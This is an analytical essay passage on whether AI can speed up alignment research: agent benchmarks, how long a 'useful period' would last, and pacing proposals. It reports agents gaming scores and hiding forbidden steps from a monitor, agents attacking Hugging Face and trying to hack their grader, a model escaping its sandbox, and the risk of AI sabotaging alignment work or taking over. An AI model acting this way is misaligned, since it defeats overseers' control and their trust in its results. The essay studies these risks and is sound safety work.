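For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

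Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. People proposed only about four ideas per failure on average, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 methods. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods differed only by random measurement error, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations of that error too high. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to beat the human ideas. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have had stronger ideas.

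The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Claude has better ideas than an alignment researcher, but stronger evidence that it can find a working method cheaply by trying a great many, which is what a company would use it for. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents benefit from human direction. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. But all of these agents had read the same survey of earlier research, and they mostly followed it. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique from 2023. When the researchers removed the survey in one run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed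 fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. The agents may not need direction from a particular researcher because they already get it from published research.

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, outdid experienced researchers' proposals on these failures and wrote two papers that experts firmly rejected. The setups differed in many ways, but the most important difference is probably that one group of agents got a score after every attempt. An agent can use its scores to tell when its project is going badly, rather than having to sense it. Poor judgement about which idea to try also matters less when each trial takes half an hour.

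Agents can also cheat to get a better score. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved confirmed cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and in others it tried to hide a forbidden step from the monitor. None of the cheating affected the reported methods. But Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In the experiment with Sonnet 5, the agent was only slightly weaker than the model it corrected, an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on Epoch's capability index and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158, a gap of less than two months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Sonnet 5 could design only training data, not new training methods. Its best solution needed 2,400 examples, which suggests that correcting known failures in a slightly stronger model can take fairly little training data.

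### Whether the decisive ability is still missing

People who expect AI to pass human level quickly can accept all of these results and say that AI has succeeded wherever it had a score to raise or a literature to follow, and failed where it had to decide for itself what counts as progress. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment needs a far better understanding of intelligence, which trying 150 variations on published techniques may never produce. If AI later learns to judge what counts as progress, it will already be doing engineering far faster than any person. On this view, people will never have a human-level researcher to work with, and they can't predict much about when AI will gain the decisive ability from how well it automates the easier parts of research.

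On the gradualist reading, AI can contribute to research before it has the judgement to direct it. Research at Anthropic has sped up while people set its direction, and AI agents have fixed known alignment failures that people chose for them. Anthropic argues that major new ideas in AI come years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, people could supply the judgement while AI does nearly everything else. This argument is stronger for making AI more capable than for aligning it, because nobody knows whether many small fixes will also be enough to align it.

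Anthropic adds that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a time and then becomes good at, as happened with explaining jokes. Anthropic offers this as a reason to expect further progress, but it doesn't rule out the pessimists' forecast, because an ability that stays poor for years and then improves quickly would arrive much as they expect.

On balance, the evidence suggests that research ability does not arrive as one package. AI can do the engineering without the judgement, and this has proved useful. A narrower version of the pessimist assumption, that the various kinds of judgement depend on one ability and will arrive together, can't be ruled out. The main evidence against it is limited to Anthropic's test of next steps, which used Claude as the judge, and some differences between a handful of runs in the NeurIPS study.

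Even if judgement arrives by degrees, AI that helps with research before its judgement is good enough could do harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor AI notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model. Benchmarks reduce this danger for known failures, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to test for. Other failures may appear only over days of work, and the agents would have far fewer chances to test corrections than they had with half-hour training runs.

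The benefit to alignment research also depends on what companies use AI for. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to The Business Times. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12 percent. The company calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally.

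## How long a useful period would have to last

Bootstrapping depends on a useful period, which starts when AI can do much of alignment research and ends when AI becomes too dangerous to rely on. That period must last at least as long as the research takes. Bootstrapping doesn't require AI that is at human level across the board, because AI can help with the research while its skills are uneven.

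### Carlsmith's sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, calls a stage much like this the "sweet spot". He sets two conditions for it:

- AI is capable enough to radically improve people's ability to deal with the risk, if they can get it to use its capabilities for that.
- AI has no real chance of disempowering humanity, given the precautions people have taken.

Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important use of AI, but he lists others. AI could find and fix weaknesses in the world's software before a rogue AI exploits them, forecast risks, or help design ways for countries to monitor whether others are keeping to an agreement. These uses may become possible at different times. For example, AI might be good enough to help people negotiate a slowdown before it is good enough to do alignment research.

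Whether AI could disempower humanity depends on people's defences as well as on the AI. A model that could take over a world with poor computer security might fail in one with good security. People can therefore extend the useful period by improving their defences, and AI can help with this.

Carlsmith's strategy is to reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible and get AI to do a huge amount of safety work. He thinks this could fail. AI may become able to take over before it becomes useful enough, in which case there is no sweet spot. Progress may be so fast that AI passes through the sweet spot before anyone gets much done, or people may be unable to get good safety work out of AI that is capable of it. After the sweet spot, people would have to rely on AI not wanting to take over. Carlsmith thinks they could still use it for safety work if they had learned to shape its motives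 well enough, but he considers this much more frightening.

Carlsmith simplifies by giving each developer one level for how capable its AI is and another for how capable it can safely be. A commenter objected that these levels differ between developers, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. One company's useful period could end when a less careful competitor builds something dangerous. Carlsmith replied that he had mentioned such complications in an earlier essay and had chosen a simple picture.

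### Thirty years of research in nine months

Nobody knows how much research alignment needs, but an invented example shows which assumptions matter. Suppose it needs 30 years of progress at the pace of a field of 500 people, and AI supplies the labour of 20,000 such researchers, or 40 times as much. If the pace of progress is proportional to labour, the research takes nine months. If it is proportional to the square root of labour, the research goes only 6.3 times as fast and takes about 4.7 years.

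In general, the research takes 30/40^λ years, where the exponent λ sets how much progress the extra labour brings.

| Exponent λ | Increase in pace | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 times | 9 months |
| 0.75 | 15.9 times | 1.9 years |
| 0.5 | 6.3 times | 4.7 years |
| 0.25 | 2.5 times | 11.9 years |

Adding more copies of the AI is an inefficient way to make up for a low exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, finishing in one year would take 900 times the labour of the original field, or 450,000 researchers.

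The exponent may be below 1 partly because some research has to happen in order. Suppose researchers have to train a model, find out what went wrong and use that to train the next one. Ten rounds of two months each take 20 months, however many researchers there are. Faster thinking helps, so 2,000 copies of an AI working at ten times human speed would be better for this than 20,000 at human speed. But faster thinking doesn't make a training run finish sooner. Copies of one model may also waste effort by having the same ideas, as Anthropic's agents did when nearly all their methods for reducing sycophancy followed one published technique.

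Experiments also need computing power. Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If AI supplies 40 times the labour but researchers get no more computing power, progress goes 6.3 times as fast, as in the square-root case. If computing power also grows 40-fold, the research again takes nine months. If it grows fourfold, the research takes 2.4 years.

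A company might be able to provide the fourfold increase just by changing its priorities. Raising safety's share of Anthropic's research computing power from July's 6 percent to 24 percent would take less than a fifth of the computing power used by the rest of its research. But the AIs doing the research also run on chips, so some of the increase would go to running them rather than to experiments.

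Human checking of the research could be an even tighter limit. If it takes a person a tenth as long to check a piece of work as to do it, 500 people checking full time can keep up with only 5,000 AI researchers. The nine months then become three years, even if everything else scales perfectly. AI could do some of the checking, but then people would have to trust that AI.

### How long the period may last by default

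Forecasts of takeoff give a rough idea of the time available, though they don't measure the useful period directly. In 2023, Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built one of the best-known models. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. Davidson guessed that this would require about 10,000 times as much effective computing power. In his model, companies gain that power by spending more and by improving chips and algorithms, and these improvements speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

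Davidson's median estimate was about three years, with roughly a one in four chance of less than one year. In the invented example, three years is enough if the exponent is at least 0.62. But the 20 percent might include little alignment research, and AI could become too dangerous well before it can do everything.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a faster takeoff, in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of the year. This gives alignment researchers about nine months, which would be just enough in the example if progress were proportional to labour and the AI started on alignment at once. At the end of 2025, the scenario's authors pushed their own forecasts back by a few years, mainly because they expected less acceleration from AI that only partly automates research. In April 2026 they brought them forward again.

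Greenblatt has estimated that people will have very helpful AI for at least six months to a year. In the example, one year would be enough only if the exponent were above 0.92.

The period could be much shorter if AI research became self-sustaining, so that each improvement in AI brought the next one sooner even without more money or chips. Suppose research speed doubles in the first year. If every doubling takes the same amount of research, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and all the rest happen within two years of the start. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, every doubling takes a year. If each takes three times as much, each doubling takes longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

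METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast, but AI could double the speed of research once without making the next doubling any quicker. The figure is also very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

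The result still surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says Greenblatt had expected AI research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration several months ahead of *AI 2027* and says a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, uses related language for AI models that build their own successors. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, was more cautious about current progress in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself, but that development could by default speed up further.

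### Buying an extra year or two

If the useful period is too short, people could try to lengthen it by slowing down. Carlsmith suggests that if they are willing to slow down only for a limited time, they should perhaps do it during this period, because an earlier pause would give them time but little help from AI, and a later one would mean working with AI that could take over. He also sees problems with waiting, since earlier pauses could give governments and companies practice at working together, and people have good reason to doubt developers who rush towards danger while promising to slow down at the last moment.

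Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment.

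Amodei was partly reacting to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. On that timeline, a useful period that began with Anthropic's alignment experiment in April 2026 and ended when such a swarm became possible would last roughly 11 to 17 months. An extra year or two would extend it to between 23 and 41 months.

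In the invented example, the plan would need an exponent of at least 0.83 to 0.95 to work in the shorter period, but only 0.59 to 0.75 with the extra time. The slowdown could therefore decide whether the plan works, but it wouldn't be enough if progress grew only with the square root of labour, which is an exponent of 0.5. It is debatable both when the period starts and when it ends. The agents in April could work only on problems with a score, and an AI able to hijack computers around the world might still be unable to get past the safeguards of a well-protected laboratory.

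The actual pauses in 2026 were much shorter, where their length is known. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused work on training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

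OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again in September. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* links this pause to several security incidents. In one, an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot, and users' images leaked. OpenAI says the pause put it at a serious competitive disadvantage. At the end of November, it was unclear whether the pause had ended.

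Anthropic postponed the initial training of its new frontier models by six weeks. It said the delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Waiting periods and capability limits

On 30 November, Amodei added specific waiting periods to his proposal. Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could get longer over time. Amodei also wants a law that would start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it substantially. He still rejects a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

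In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that even if six more generations of models pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, the company will have gained only 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems, whatever its competitors do.

By the same arithmetic, the wait Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days over six generations, roughly the lower half of the extra year or two. These figures are probably too high, because companies could continue capability research with their previous model during the wait. Besides adding delay, Anthropic's rule could give its safety researchers a better assistant than its capability researchers have for two weeks, because the rule doesn't stop the company from using the new model for alignment.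 How much they gain will depend on how much computing power Anthropic gives them to run the model.

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Society would set the limits and could raise them as confidence in alignment and security grows. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each threshold. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what models do, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

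The proposed limits come close to defining the end of the useful period, but the way they would be measured has a serious gap. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Progress on Epoch's capability index became nearly twice as fast around the time reasoning models arrived, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss the kind of advance that matters. Altman and Brockman also don't say who would enforce the limits.

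One company or country can't guarantee a longer useful period by slowing down, because others may continue. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call in September, while President Trump rejected it and China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

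Some of what Amodei asked for has happened since. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a voluntary agreement between the government and leading AI companies recommends something similar to the embedded evaluators he wanted. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company with about as much access as its staff, so they could confirm whether it was slowing down. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

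### Whether AI would use the time well

More time helps only if alignment catches up in that time, and the same AI that speeds up alignment research also speeds up research into more capable AI. Carlsmith worries that AI may be able to automate capability research much earlier than alignment research, and that companies may not put enough resources into safety. If human labor still limited the pace of alignment research but not of capability research, he thinks companies would probably soon build AI they couldn't control, unless they held back a great deal.

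A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, another of Carlsmith's essays, argues that this disadvantage may remain no matter how much effort goes into removing it. Companies can judge progress in capabilities by objective results such as revenue, but they can judge alignment only by human opinion, which may be wrong. They can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, whereas a failure of alignment could be permanent.

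Carlsmith replies that alignment doesn't have to outpace capability research running at full speed, because people can both speed up safety work and hold back capabilities, and AI can help with both. A waiting period does this by letting safety researchers use a new model first. The commenter may well be right that capability research is easier to automate, but if it is only moderately easier, giving alignment more computing power and more time could offset the advantage.

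A power-seeking AI could also work against its users by doing capability research well and deliberately doing alignment research badly. Amodei's account of the Hugging Face incident shows a simpler problem. Agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Alignment researchers could hardly rely on such agents' results without another way to measure those results.

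Carlsmith's definition of the sweet spot requires that AI be unable to take over, but not that it have good motives. People could therefore keep an untrustworthy AI under guard and still use some of its work. To catch deliberate failures, they could test it on problems whose answers they already know. This works only if the AI can't tell these problems from real ones. Developers would have to measure ordinary cheating separately. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* discusses a plan that begins by confirming that AI agents aren't scheming. Its definition of scheming requires a hidden objective that the AI pursues strategically, so an agent that sometimes cheats to get a better score could still pass that check.

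Some critics think people need a breakthrough in alignment before they can use AI to work on it at all. Carlsmith reports that in early 2024, MIRI's leaders thought humanity should first make people more intelligent and then leave alignment to those people. This would probably take a long time, so it would also require a long pause in AI development. Carlsmith thinks the objections aren't strong enough to justify giving up on AI's help before anyone has made a very serious attempt to use it. But he accepts that the attempt may fail, in which case a long slowdown might be unavoidable.

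Even an honest AI could produce research that people can't judge, and then more labour might only produce more mistakes. Carlsmith thinks forecasting is promising because events show whether a forecast was right. Developers could ask an AI to predict how a new model will behave before they test it, then score the predictions. A good record would give them some reason to trust the AI's judgement about the next model, but less reason to trust it about a model powerful enough to be dangerous if the prediction is wrong.
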